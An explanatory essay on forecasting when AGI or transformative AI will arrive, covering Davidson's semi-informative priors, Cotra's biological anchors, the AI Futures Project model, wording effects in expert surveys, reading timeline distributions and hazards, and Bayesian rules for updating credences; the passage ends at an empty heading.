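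Laplace's rule has an absurd consequence, however. The founders of the field should have given themselves a 50% chance of AGI in the first year and 91% within ten years. If a trial is a month instead of a year, the ten-year figure becomes 99%. Davidson's remedy was to keep the one imaginary success and add many more imaginary failures, so that the record starts with m imaginary trials, of which one succeeded. The chance of success in the first real year is then 1/m. After n real failures the record has n + m trials and still one success, so the chance in the next year is

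1 / (n + m)

With m = 300 and n = 64, the chance of AGI in 2021 is 1/364, and the chance of no AGI in 2021 is 363/364. If 2021 passes without AGI, the chance of none in 2022 is 364/365, and so on up to 378/379 for 2036. To find the chance of no AGI in all 16 years, multiply these fractions together:

363/364 × 364/365 × ... × 378/379 = 363/379

Each denominator cancels the next numerator, so only the first numerator and the last denominator remain. The chance of AGI by the end of 2036 is therefore 16/379, or about 4%. For other values of m it is 16/(m + 79).

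| Chance in the first year | Where the figure comes from | Chance of AGI by the end of 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | Laplace's rule | 20% |
| 1/50 | Ambitious technologies, optimistic reading | 12% |
| 1/130 | Transformative technologies (an upper limit) | 7.7% |
| 1/170 | Mathematical conjectures | 6.4% |
| 1/300 | Davidson's central figure | 4.2% |
| 1/1,000 | Bottom of Davidson's range | 1.5% |

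If the yearly chance of AGI starts at 1/300, six decades of failure lower it only to 1/364. Davidson concludes that the failure so far is not strong evidence against AGI by 2036. In this framework, anyone whose probability of AGI by 2036 is well below 5% must base it mainly on their prior, having expected before the research began that AGI would take hundreds or thousands of years.

The number of imaginary successes controls how quickly failures lower the estimate. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) describes a person whose estimate starts at 1/100 and who then sees 100 failures. With one imaginary success, the estimate falls to 1/200. With ten, it falls only to 1/110, because the person started out much more certain of how hard the problem was. Davidson preferred to use between a half and one imaginary success, and found that the choice made little difference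 when the first-year chance was low.

The starting date also matters less than it seems to, because ancient years, when technology advanced slowly, should each count as much less than one trial. If the count starts in 5000 BC, on the view that people have been trying to automate their work since then, this weighting lowers the 4.2% to about 3%. Counting every year equally would lower it to 0.22%.

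### From 4% to 8%

Davidson also tried treating each 1% increase in the total research done so far as a trial, instead of each calendar year. AI research was growing quickly, so a year in the 2020s contained far more of it than a year in the 1960s. He took 4.3% a year as the normal growth rate for a research field and about 11% as the rate for AI. His estimate would have stayed at 4% if AI had grown at the normal rate, but at 11% it rose to about 8%.

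He then counted as a trial each 1% increase in the most computing power (compute) anyone had used to develop an AI system. This gave still higher figures, because compute was getting cheaper while spending on it rose. Training GPT-3, the largest run when he was writing, had cost around $4.6 million. He considered scenarios in which the largest run by 2036 would cost $100 million or $100 billion. His central estimate with these trials was 15%, which he lowered to 13% after varying the other inputs.

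Davidson gave the three ways of counting equal weight, and the average of 4%, 8% and 13% is about 8%. In a more elaborate calculation, he set aside 10% for the possibility that AGI is impossible and reduced the weight of versions that had made AGI by 2020 more probable. The central figure was again 8%, and inputs he considered low and high gave 1% and 18%. He set the weights by intuition and described the results as reasonable degrees of belief, not objective chances.

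A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* called the method useless, arguing that AGI has no clear-cut "first trial" for a probability to describe. Nobody made a separate attempt at AGI each year, but one can describe the same prior without trials, as a distribution over how many years of effort AGI will take. Setting m = 300 means assuming that AGI is as likely as not to take more than 299 years. This description avoids the objection, but it also shows how much the prior depends on m, which Davidson chose from weak comparisons.

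### What the method leaves out

Davidson asks the reader to imagine going into isolation in 1956 and receiving one message a year with the number of AI researchers, the amount of compute in use and the news that AGI does not exist yet. He left out what AI systems can do and any view about which steps toward AGI remain, because he wanted a prior that people could combine with such evidence afterwards.

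The omission can make the answer too high or too low. Davidson noted that his near-term probabilities were probably too high, since the AI systems of 2020 were nowhere near AGI. Now the omission makes the answer too low. By the end of 2026 there will have been 70 failures, so with m = 300, the chance of AGI in the ten years to the end of 2036 is 10/379, or 2.6%. The calendar-year version's probability has therefore fallen over six years in which AI systems came to write most of the code at leading AI companies. Anyone who has followed those years and quotes the prior as their credence would be ignoring evidence they have.

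Someone who in 2021 accepted Davidson's 8% probability of AGI by 2036 and now gives it 60% has moved from odds of 2:23 to 3:2. By Bayes' rule, they must think that everything they have learned since is about 17 times as probable if AGI arrives by 2036 as if it doesn't. Four unrelated findings, each twice as probable if AGI arrives by then, would together multiply the odds by 16. But findings about AI are rarely unrelated. More compute makes AI more capable, which brings in revenue, which pays for more compute. Someone who multiplies the odds separately for each of these counts some of the same evidence more than once.

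### Biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors", the brain-based cost model behind some of Karnofsky's figures, was an early attempt to use evidence about AI itself. Her estimates of the compute required varied enormously. A brain performs about 10^24 operations by age 30, while repeating the work of evolution might take 10^41. Cotra's best guess was an 18% chance of transformative AI by 2036, but she thought anything from 2% to 45% could be defensible.

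Karnofsky agreed with most of the criticism he had heard of this method. It assumes that developers will build transformative AI by brute trial and error once they can pay for the compute, and he thought they almost certainly wouldn't. Transformative AI could come later because suitable training data is hard to get, or sooner because of a breakthrough in algorithms.

He used the model to set rough limits on his credence instead of copying its output. Cotra's projections implied that even some extremely large training runs would be affordable by 2060, so he would be mildly surprised if transformative AI had not arrived by then. On most subjects, he would express mild surprise as a credence of 60 or 65%. But he thought the burden of proof lay with people predicting something so dramatic, so he lowered the number to 50%.

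### The AI Futures Project's model

A more recent example is the AI Futures Project's model, which Kokotajlo and his colleagues Eli Lifland and Brendan Halstead revised in mid-2026. Its first milestone is an "Automated Coder", an AI so good at programming that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. The model projects the growth of "effective compute", which is training compute adjusted for software improvements, and requires an estimate of how much of it an Automated Coder would need.

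The original version got this from time horizons. The evaluation group METR measures how long programming tasks take a skilled person, and finds the length of task that an AI completes about half the time. That length has been growing roughly exponentially, so one can extend the trend, but it is hard to say how far. If AI can do 8-hour tasks now and that length doubles every four months, an Automated Coder is 16 months away if it has to manage 128-hour tasks, and 32 months away if it has to manage 2,048-hour tasks, about a year of a person's work. The AI Futures forecasters are not sure that any finite length would be the right threshold, and people also disagree sharply about how much the trend will speed up.

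The revision added two other ways to set the requirement. One is to extend the leading company's revenue to a level that, in the authors' judgment, it would reach only with an Automated Coder. The authors put most weight on the other, called coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes software engineers at the companies trying to build AGI. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so the authors track the uplift minus 1 and assume in a simplified version that it grows exponentially:

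months remaining = doubling time × log₂((uplift needed − 1) / (uplift now − 1))

Kokotajlo's central guesses were an uplift of 2 now, an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder, and a doubling time of 5 months for the uplift minus 1. Growing from 1 to 19 takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which leads to the spring of 2028.

The present uplift is the least well supported of these numbers. A METR study estimated it at between 1.04 and 1.2, though METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Staff at the AI company Anthropic put it at about 4 in an April 2026 survey, probably an overestimate. Starting from 1.2 instead of 2 lengthens the wait to about 33 months, and starting from 4 shortens it to 13.

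The full model allows for AI speeding up AI research and for changes in the growth of compute and staff. It runs many simulations with different values for the uncertain inputs. Each author chooses their own inputs and weights for the three methods, so the output reflects the author's opinions as well as the evidence. Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave him nearly the same date, and became somewhat more confident. The agreement deserves some weight because he picked his inputs before seeing the results. But he picked all of them himself and already had views about timelines, and all three methods rely on the same projection of effective compute.

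Halstead, Lifland and Kokotajlo also keep their own credences separate from the model's output. With Halstead's inputs, the model gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. Halstead thought this too confident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%, partly to allow for problems nobody had thought of. Lifland also moved toward later dates, because the model might contain mistakes and a shortage of training data might slow progress. Kokotajlo moved one month earlier after comparing events with *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario that the group published in 2025. He judged that reality was moving at about 75% of the scenario's speed, which would bring an Automated Coder in mid-2027.

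Even these adjusted numbers are conditional on AI advancing as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down. Suppose a reader accepts Halstead's 60% for an Automated Coder by January 2030 on that condition. If they think there is a 20% chance of a serious slowdown, and would lower the 60% to 20% in that case, their overall credence should be 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 52%.

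## The event and the range of years in a timeline claim

Halstead's 60% is conditional on no slowdown, and a reader who forgets this will misreport what it forecasts. Forecasters can also be unclear about this condition. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project admitted that it had not made clear whether its dates were for the actual world or for one in which AI advances as fast as is technically feasible. Its published notes implied the first, but some of its forecasters had been assuming the second.

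People often only partly specify the event and the range of years in a timeline claim. Someone who says "50% by 2040" may be thinking of a machine that passes certain tests, or of an economy growing several times faster than today's. They may have a firm view about how likely the event is to happen in the 2040s if it hasn't happened by then, or may never have considered it.

### What has to happen

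Many definitions of advanced AI are based on what it can do, but they differ on which work it must do, how well and at what cost. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) asked AI researchers about a demanding milestone, "high-level machine intelligence". It requires unaided machines to do every task, including surgery and folding laundry, better and more cheaply than human workers.

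The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs forecasting tournaments and surveys of experts, excludes physical work from its definition of AGI. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that beats a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in the job. The system can cost up to five times as much as the equivalent human labor, so an AI lawyer three times as expensive as a human one could meet this standard and fail the researchers' standard. Kokotajlo and his colleagues use a third standard, which the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) calls Top-Expert-Dominating AI. It requires a system to match or beat top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and the definition does not mention cost.

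Other definitions concern what AI does to the world. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord loosely defines transformative AI as AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. This could happen well after AI can do the work, because laws, habits or a shortage of chips might keep people from using it. It could also happen before AI is fully general, if AI became good enough at the few tasks that matter most for research.

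Forecasts depend heavily on how the event is defined. In 2022 the Institute ran a four-month tournament on catastrophic risks with 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with a record of accuracy on mostly short-range questions. Hadshar (2023) collects their answers about AI in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* The superforecasters' median date for "advanced AI" was 2060. To count, a single system had to pass a two-hour Turing test against judges trying to identify it as a machine, answer questions in many fields, solve programming problems like those in job interviews, and learn an old Atari game within 100 hours of play.

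In a survey after the tournament, superforecasters gave a 13% chance by 2070 to AGI, defined as cheap AI that could fully replace human labor, or AI that changed the world about as much. They gave a 3.8% chance by 2070 to "transformative AI", defined as a year in which world output is more than 15% above its previous peak. These answers can be consistent, because replacing all human labor is harder than passing four tests, and even then output might grow more slowly than 15% a year. But a writer summarizing superforecasters' views on AGI could cite the same group for either 50% by 2060 or less than 4% by 2070.

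Some of the other answers are inconsistent. The survey also asked whether world output would exceed its previous peak by more than 15% in any year up to 2100, without calling this transformative AI. The AI specialists' median answer was 5%. Their median was 15% when the survey asked about the same growth by 2070 and called it "transformative AI". Anything that happens by 2070 has also happened by 2100, so the probability for 2100 should be at least as high as the one for 2070. The small sample of 23 specialists doesn't explain the inconsistency, because if each of them had answered both questions consistently, their medians would have been consistent too.

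### Every task and every occupation

The best-known wording effect comes from a 2016 survey by Grace and colleagues. The 352 researchers who responded had published at two leading machine learning conferences. The survey team asked most of them when machines would be better and cheaper than people at every task, and the combined forecast gave a 50% chance of this within 45 years, by 2061. The team asked the rest when every occupation would be fully automatable, meaning that for any job, people could build machines to do it better and more cheaply than human workers. That forecast gave a 50% chance within 122 years, by 2138.

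The two forecasts seem inconsistent. A job consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every job, or nearly every job. Neither question was about whether employers would replace anyone. The answers about single jobs were just as strange. Among researchers whose first degrees were from Asia, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task within 30 years, but the chance that the job of AI researcher could be automated did not reach 50% for 109 years.

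This survey was one of the sources for Karnofsky's estimate of a 50% chance by 2060. He took the gap as a sign that the researchers had not thought very hard about the questions. If he had used the answers about occupations instead, the survey would have moved his estimate toward the next century.

The gap was still there when the team repeated the exercise. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, report surveys from 2022 and 2023, the second with 2,778 respondents:

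| Year of the survey | Even chance of machines beating people at every task | Even chance that every occupation is automatable |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

Grace and colleagues do not know what causes the difference, but they point out that the two questions differed. Only the people asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The people asked about occupations had first given dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had then named a job that they expected to be among the last to go. Those earlier questions may have reminded them of obstacles that the other group overlooked, in which case the later dates deserve more trust than they usually get. The questions may also have made them focus on the job they thought hardest to automate, in which case the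 later dates deserve less trust than they usually get.

### Asking for a year and asking for a probability

The surveys also varied the form of the question. In 2023, half the respondents estimated the number of years within which the milestone had a 10%, 50% and 90% probability of arriving. The other half estimated the probability that it would arrive within three set periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years.

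Both forms of the question measure the same opinion. If you think machines have a 50% chance of beating people at every task by 2040, you should answer "2040" when asked for your 50% year and "50%" when asked about 2040. The researchers assigned the forms at random, so the two halves' answers should have differed only by chance. But respondents who gave years reached 50% in 2040, after 17 years, while those who gave probabilities reached it in 2057, after 34 years. The published date of 2047 combines the two results and isn't very close to either.

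In the 2016 and 2022 surveys too, answers from people who supplied probabilities implied later dates than answers from people who supplied years. Psychologists had already documented this effect in other forecasts, but their work did not clearly show which form of question produces more accurate answers, so Grace and colleagues averaged the two. The effect probably arises because most respondents were forming an opinion on the spot, so the numbers in the question could influence their answers. Only 7.6% of respondents to the 2023 survey said they had thought extensively about when AI would become smarter than people.

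This makes any single survey result less trustworthy than a change between surveys that used the same questions. In 2022, the forecast for every task, with both forms of the question combined, was 37 years ahead when counted from 2023. A year later, even the half of respondents who gave the later dates said 34 years, so something other than the wording had moved their opinions. Forecasters can also check themselves for this effect by writing down the year by which they think a milestone is 50% likely, waiting a day or two, and then estimating how likely it is by that year. If the second answer is 30%, the original 50% was not a stable credence.

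### When a panel has to agree

Forecasters who want to score answers need a way to decide whether the event has happened. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public, often leaves this to its panelists. In its eighth wave, in April and May 2026, it asked for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panelists would agree that AGI exists. It then asked when this would happen, assuming it did.

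The median expert gave the event an 80% probability. If it did happen, they put the chance at 25% by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

The condition is easy to miss in the Forecasting Research Institute's article, where the heading above these results describes experts as expecting AGI before 2100 "with a median forecast that it will occur by 2050". The 50% for 2050 applies only within the 80% chance of AGI before 2100. Multiplying the two gives 40% by 2050, and the same method gives 20% by 2039 and 60% by 2065. The unconditional probability that the panel will have agreed therefore reaches 50% somewhere in the late 2050s. This is only approximate, because the expert with the median answer to one question need not have the median answer to the other. Another difficulty is that a footnote to the article describes the milestone as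 beating top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, which is a higher standard of skill than the 90th percentile.

The question also requires a forecast of the panel's judgment. Suppose you are 90% confident that AGI will exist before 2100 but expect experts to keep raising their standard for what counts as AGI. You might then give only a 70% chance that most of them will agree it exists, and a reader who took this as your credence in AGI would underestimate your confidence.

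LEAP's report on its first waves made a mistake of this kind when it stated that the average expert saw a 23% chance that the world in 2030 would most closely match a scenario of "rapid" AI progress. As *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) pointed out, the survey had instead asked what percentage of panelists "will choose" each scenario at the end of 2030. In *explaining a subtle but important error in the leap survey*, titotal, a pseudonymous writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, worked out how much the difference could matter.

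Take an expert whose credence in rapid progress is 23%. Ask them instead for the probability that "rapid" will be the panel's most common choice, and they have to allow for the panel being wrong. If they think the panel would choose "rapid" 90% of the time when progress had been rapid and 20% of the time when it had not, the answer is

0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2 = 0.36

A survey can also ask the same expert what share of panelists will choose "rapid". Suppose the expert expects 85% of the panel to choose it if progress is rapid and 20% otherwise. If the survey penalizes squared error, as this one did, the expert's best answer is the average of the two shares, weighted by probability, which is about 35%. If it penalizes absolute error, the best answer is 20%, the share the expert considers more likely. An expert with the same opinion throughout could therefore correctly answer 23%, 36%, 35% or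 20%.

Few respondents are likely to have done these sums in the middle of a long survey. The question took up three and a half pages, and at least one superforecaster admitted misreading it. For this reason titotal doubts that anyone can say what the 23% means. The Institute corrected its wording to say that the average expert "thinks that 23% of LEAP panelists" will pick the rapid scenario. It defended asking about the panel, arguing that nobody can directly score a forecast of something as loose as "rapid progress" and that a panel's verdict is more trustworthy than one expert's. It also said that the mistake did not undermine the report's main findings, and titotal accepted this.

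Both sides have a point, and titotal's remedy would satisfy both by asking people what they think will happen and, separately, what they think the panel will say. The eighth wave's question about AGI at least asks for a probability instead of a share, but it still has no companion question about AGI itself.

### How vague a milestone can be

Ord disagrees with people who conclude from all this that terms such as "AGI" are useless. He compares AI forecasters to hikers looking up at a mountain whose peak rises above the clouds. As they climb, the air becomes hazy, then thick, then slowly clears, and they can't say at which step they entered or left the cloud. They were still right to plan for it by bringing ropes for the part with poor visibility and cameras for the view from above. AGI is the cloud, and superintelligence is the clear air above it. Ord adds that such concepts were most useful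 when AGI was still far off, and that it is already getting misty. An article in *Nature* in February 2026 argued that existing AI should count as AGI. Ord would require a bit more, but considers the matter debatable.

The analogy is a good defense of using vague terms for planning, but a weaker defense of attaching precise percentages to them, and it becomes weaker still as the expected date gets closer. Suppose reasonable people end up disagreeing by three years about when AGI arrived. That disagreement hardly matters to a forecast centered 50 years away, but in a forecast centered 5 years away, those three years may contain a third of the probability. The average forecast on the website Metaculus fell from roughly 50 years away to about 5 over a five-year period.

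A vague forecast is also hard to prove wrong. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives Anthropic some credit for making a prediction at all, but its author had to write a more precise version of the prediction before anyone could show whether it was true or false.

### Reading a whole distribution

Once the event is clearly enough defined, a forecaster can describe its timing with a cumulative curve, which gives the probability that the event will have happened by each year. The curve never falls, and it levels off below 100% if the forecaster thinks the event may never happen. Grace and colleagues draw a curve through each respondent's three answers and then average the curves.

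Ord reproduces a probability distribution by Kokotajlo for the year when AI becomes at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The cumulative probability reaches 10% in 2027, 27% during 2028, 50% in 2030 (the median) and 90% some time after 2050. The 80% interval therefore runs from 2027 to after 2050, with a 10% chance of an earlier date and a 10% chance of a later date or never.

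The same opinion can also be drawn as a density, which shows how much probability falls in each year and so how steeply the cumulative curve is rising. Kokotajlo's density peaks in 2028, so 2028 is the mode, the most likely single year. Yet he gives only a 27% chance that the milestone will have arrived by then. The density has a short, steep side before the peak and a long tail after it, which holds most of the probability.

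The hazard is the chance that the milestone arrives in a given year if it has not arrived before:

hazard = probability of arrival in that year / probability of no arrival before that year

Ord divides Kokotajlo's distribution into American presidential terms, which is enough to calculate rough hazards:

| Period | Probability in the period | Probability per year | Probability by the end of the period | Average yearly hazard |
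|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 to January 2029 | 28% | about 10 points | 28% | about 10% |
| January 2029 to January 2033 | 35% | 8.75 points | 63% | 15% |
| January 2033 to January 2037 | 13% | 3.25 points | 76% | 10% |

In the term that begins in 2033, the yearly probability that the milestone arrives is well under half what it was in the term before. The hazard, which is the chance of arrival given that the milestone hasn't arrived yet, falls by only a third. Kokotajlo thinks the milestone is fairly unlikely to arrive between 2033 and 2037, mainly because it will probably have arrived already. If it hasn't, he still gives it about a one in three chance of arriving in those four years.

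The table also shows a weakness of the mode. The most likely period depends on how finely the forecaster divides up time. The most likely single year, 2028, is in the current presidential term, but the most likely term is the next one.

Confusing the mode with the median has caused trouble. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) set *AI 2027* in the year they then thought most likely for AGI. In November 2025 they added a note "to prevent misunderstandings", saying that they did not know exactly when AGI would be built and that their medians were somewhat later than 2027. Ord expects many people to treat the scenario as a failed prediction anyway if 2027 passes uneventfully. He says most people take a named year as the point when they can start complaining.

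The median can mislead as well, because it gives no sign of how far the years on either side extend. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published these dates for an Automated Coder in August:

| Forecaster | 10% by | 50% by | 90% by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
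| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Lifland's interval extends about two and a half years before his median and nearly 41 years after it, so "2030, give or take a few years" would be a poor summary. The dates 2027 and 2070 would be better, even without the median.

Distributions can also overlap far more than their medians suggest. In 2023 Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil forecast when AI could replace people in 99% of the jobs that were then fully remote, and their medians were 4, 13 and 40 years away. Ord plots the three curves together. They have the same lopsided shape, stretched by different amounts, and they overlap a good deal, so Kokotajlo and Erdil thought many of the same years were possible.

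Ord argues that everyone's distribution should be broad because experts disagree so much. His median for transformative AI, as he defines it, is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years away. His median is eight years later than Kokotajlo's, but some of that gap may come from his definition, which requires AI to have already begun speeding up science.

Kokotajlo's curve, which put roughly 10% on Top-Expert-Dominating AI arriving before 2028, is already out of date. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 10, 2026), the forecasters, including Kokotajlo, gave it between 35% and 65%, again assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. A newspaper that compared only the old and new medians would report a shift of about two years and miss that the probability of arrival within about a year had more than tripled.

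### Why forecasters do not give an average year

A mean date is sensitive to very late years, but a worse problem is that "never" is not a year and cannot be averaged with the others. If you treat it as infinitely far away, even a 1% chance of it makes the mean infinite. If you leave it out, you get the mean date assuming AGI arrives, which is a different quantity. Lewis, in *What Do You Mean by a Two-Year AGI Timeline?*, prefers the median or another percentile partly for this reason.

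The mean can fail even for someone who is sure that AGI will come eventually. In the calendar-year version of Davidson's method, with a first-year chance of 1/300, the chance of still having no AGI k years after 2020 is

363 / (363 + k)

The probability that the event has not yet happened approaches zero over time and equals one half after 363 years, so the median is the year 2383. The average waiting time is the sum of these probabilities over every future year. That sum is infinite, because the probability of the event arriving in a given year falls too slowly to offset how distant the year is.

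A forecast has a median year only if its cumulative probability reaches 50%. Someone who gives AGI a 40% chance of ever being built has no median year and should not invent one to answer a survey question. For the same reason, someone who gives an 80% chance of AGI before 2100 cannot name the upper end of their 80% interval without estimating the chance of AGI in the following century. The safest way to report such forecasts is to give probabilities for a few fixed dates and for AGI never being built.

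### Checking the years between the numbers

Probabilities for a few fixed dates also imply probabilities for the periods between them, which the forecaster may not believe. In 2022 Cotra revised her earlier forecast and gave transformative AI a 35% chance by 2036, 50% by 2040 and 60% by 2050. These figures imply that the probability rises by an average of 3.75 percentage points a year between 2036 and 2040, but by only 1 point a year in the 2040s.

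Cotra's figures give a 50% chance that transformative AI arrives by the end of 2040 and a 10% chance that it arrives in the following ten years. If it hasn't arrived by the end of 2040, only the remaining 50% is still possible, so the chance that it arrives in the 2040s becomes 10/50, or 20%. The yearly hazard drops from about 6.3% in the late 2030s to about 2.2% in the 2040s.

A reader raised this at the time and found 20% much too low. Cotra said her numbers might shift with more reflection, but she defended their general shape. Spending on training AI was rising fast from a low level, and each year of rapid growth brought a real chance of success. By the 2040s or 2050s, developers would be spending tens of billions of dollars on training and could not keep multiplying that amount, so progress would slow and the hazard would fall. The reader agreed that growth would slow eventually, but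 replied that these numbers require it to slow right around 2040. Someone unsure whether the slowdown comes in 2035 or 2050 should have a hazard that declines gradually across those years. This objection seems right, and it applies more to the sudden drop than to the decline itself.

A hazard can also fall, as it does in Davidson's method, because each year without AGI is evidence that AGI is hard. Suppose you give equal credence to two views, one on which AGI is fairly easy and has a 20% chance of arriving each year, and one on which it is hard and has a 1% chance. Your hazard in the first year is the average, 10.5%. After ten years without AGI, your credence in the easy view should fall to about 11%, because the chance of such a long wait was only 11% on the easy view and 90% on the hard one. Your hazard should then be about 3%, even though neither view includes any slowdown in research.

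The same check can be applied to Halstead's August figures for an Automated Coder, which are 60% by January 2030, 80% by January 2035 and 90% by January 2050. If there is no Automated Coder in January 2030, his figures imply an even chance of one within the next five years. If there is still none in January 2035, they imply an even chance of one within the next fifteen. He might well accept this, since having none by 2035 would suggest an obstacle that nobody had understood.

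A forecaster who finds such a consequence unbelievable has to change at least one of the numbers. If Cotra had kept 50% by 2040 and thought the hazard of the late 2030s would continue through the following decade, she would have had to raise her figure for 2050 from 60% to about 74%. If she had been surer of the 60%, she could have lowered the 50% instead, which would have moved her median into the 2040s.

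## How credences should move as evidence comes in

Cotra's credence in transformative AI by 2036 also rose between reports, from 18% in 2020 to 35% two years later. Each forecast could be consistent with the rules of probability, because those rules cover only credences held at the same time. A further rule connects a person's current credence with the ones they expect to have later. It allows a change like Cotra's, but limits how likely that change should have seemed in 2020.

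### Today's credence as an average of tomorrow's

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher then working at Open Philanthropy, explained the rule in 2023 with an example about the risk of AI catastrophe, though it applies equally to the date of AGI. Suppose you are 80% confident that the next big AI model will be "scary smart", whatever that means to you. If it is, you will give a 50% probability to "doom", an existential catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. If it isn't, you will give doom 10%. Your credence in doom today should then be

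0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%

The sum adds up the two ways doom could happen, with a scary smart model and without one. For any claim H and any evidence E that may or may not turn up:

P(H) = P(E) × P(H given E) + P(not E) × P(H given not E)

So far this concerns only credences held today. Now suppose that by tomorrow you will learn whether E is true, and that you will condition on what you learn. Your credence in H will then be P(H given E) if E is true and P(H given not E) if it isn't. The right-hand side is the average of these two possible credences, weighted by how likely you are to have each, so today's credence equals the expected value of tomorrow's.

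It follows that the expected change is zero. A good Bayesian can still predict which way they will probably move, though many people conclude otherwise. In Carlsmith's example, you have an 80% chance of going up by 8 points and a 20% chance of going down by 32, which balance. Similarly, if you are 99% sure who won yesterday's election and are about to open the newspaper, you should be 99% sure that your credence is about to rise. The rise would be only one point, and there is a 1% chance of a 99-point fall.

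Someone who breaks the rule can lose money for certain. Carlsmith imagines a person who says today that they would give doom a 20% chance if the next model were scary smart. They agree that, if such a model appears, they will sell for $30 a ticket that pays $100 if doom occurs. They expect to value the ticket at only $20 by then, so this looks like a good deal. But when the model appears, it frightens them and their credence jumps to 50%. They still have to sell the ticket for $30, although they now value it at $50. If they buy it back for $50, they lose $20 whether or not doom occurs.

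The forecaster loses $20 on the first deal if a scary smart model appears and nothing if the model is unimpressive, but a side bet can make them lose money in both cases. Because they are 80% confident that a scary smart model will appear, they should also be willing to pay $16 for a ticket that pays $20 if one does. If one appears, their $4 profit on the ticket reduces the $20 loss to $16. If not, they lose the $16 they paid for the ticket. Nobody could spend winnings from a bet on doom, but the same trades would work for an ordinary event.

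The loss shows that the person's 20% and 50% are inconsistent, but not which of them is wrong. Carlsmith usually trusts his future self, who will have seen more evidence. But someone afraid of flying may know that their estimate of the chance of a crash will rise sharply when they board, and they shouldn't raise it in advance. The rule applies to future credences that you expect to be sensible responses to evidence.

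It also assumes that you can tell what your evidence is. *Updating for Externalists* reports a result by the philosopher Bernhard Salow about people who can't always tell. If they condition on their evidence in the usual way, they can design experiments that are guaranteed to raise their credence in a claim, whether or not it is true.

### How likely a large rise can be

Suppose your credence in AGI by 2030 is 5%. Let q be the probability that it will ever reach 40%. If you stop the clock at the moment it does, your average credence over all the ways things could go is at least q × 40%, because in the other cases it can't be lower than zero. The average must equal 5%, so q is at most 5/40, or 1 in 8. In general, the chance that a credence ever rises to x times its present level is at most

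1 / x

The chance is usually lower, since it reaches 1 in 8 only if your credence drops to zero whenever it fails to reach 40%. If it would otherwise settle at 2%, the chance is about 1 in 13. The same limit applies to the doubts of someone who is nearly certain. Someone who gives AGI by 2030 a 95% probability should see at most a 1 in 8 chance of ever dropping to 60%, because their doubt would have to rise from 5% to 40%. Cotra's rise from 18% to 35% was not surprising by this standard, since in 2020 it should have looked at most about 51% likely.

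A related limit applies to single pieces of evidence. If you thought a result had a 60% probability, seeing it can multiply your credence in anything by at most 1/0.6, so 5% can become at most 8.3%. It is therefore hard to claim consistently both that a new model is about what you expected and that it has made you take AGI by 2030 seriously.

Carlsmith found a problem of this kind in his own work. In a 2021 report he had given 5% to doom by 2070 and 65% to the kind of advanced AI that might cause it. Together these implied that he would be about 92% confident of avoiding doom once such AI existed. On reflection he expected to be much more frightened than that, and he soon raised the 5% to over 10%.

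The limits are hard to apply to numbers that people make up on request. Carlsmith imagines someone who is pressed for the probability that the next president is a potato, and says one in 10^50, then a moment later one in 10^40. By the 1/x bound, they should have given that revision at most a one in ten billion chance, but it happened only because both answers were careless. Carlsmith also warns against staying close to an old number for the sake of consistency. If the 5% was a mistake, the right response is to admit it and move at once to whatever the evidence supports.

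### How much movement to expect

The rule also implies how much a credence should move in total. One can measure the uncertainty in a credence p as p × (1 − p), which is 0.25 at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%. If a forecaster follows the rule, the expected square of a change in credence equals the expected drop in this uncertainty. In Carlsmith's example, the uncertainty is 0.2436 now and will average 0.218 after the new model appears, a drop of 0.0256. The credence has an 80% chance of changing by 0.08 and a 20% chance of changing by 0.32, so the square of the change also averages 0.0256.

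If a credence starts at 50% and is updated rationally, the squares of its changes should add up to 0.25 on average by the time the question is settled. It would take 2,500 changes of one percentage point to reach that total, or one a week for 48 years. The essay *You should update by +-1% on AI doom surprisingly frequently* argues that changing by one percentage point in most weeks is consistent with rational updating. It suggests that people tend to make larger changes partly because they only occasionally sit down to work out a new number.

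Large swings back and forth are harder to justify. A person who goes from 20% to 30% and back should have given that round trip at most a 7 in 12 chance beforehand, and ten such trips in a row a chance of less than half a percent. Many people, including Carlsmith, report swings like this. Katja Grace, who led the surveys of AI researchers, suggested to him that people may be able to keep only some of their evidence in mind at once, so the number they give depends on what they happen to be thinking about.

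### Rational changes that others can see coming

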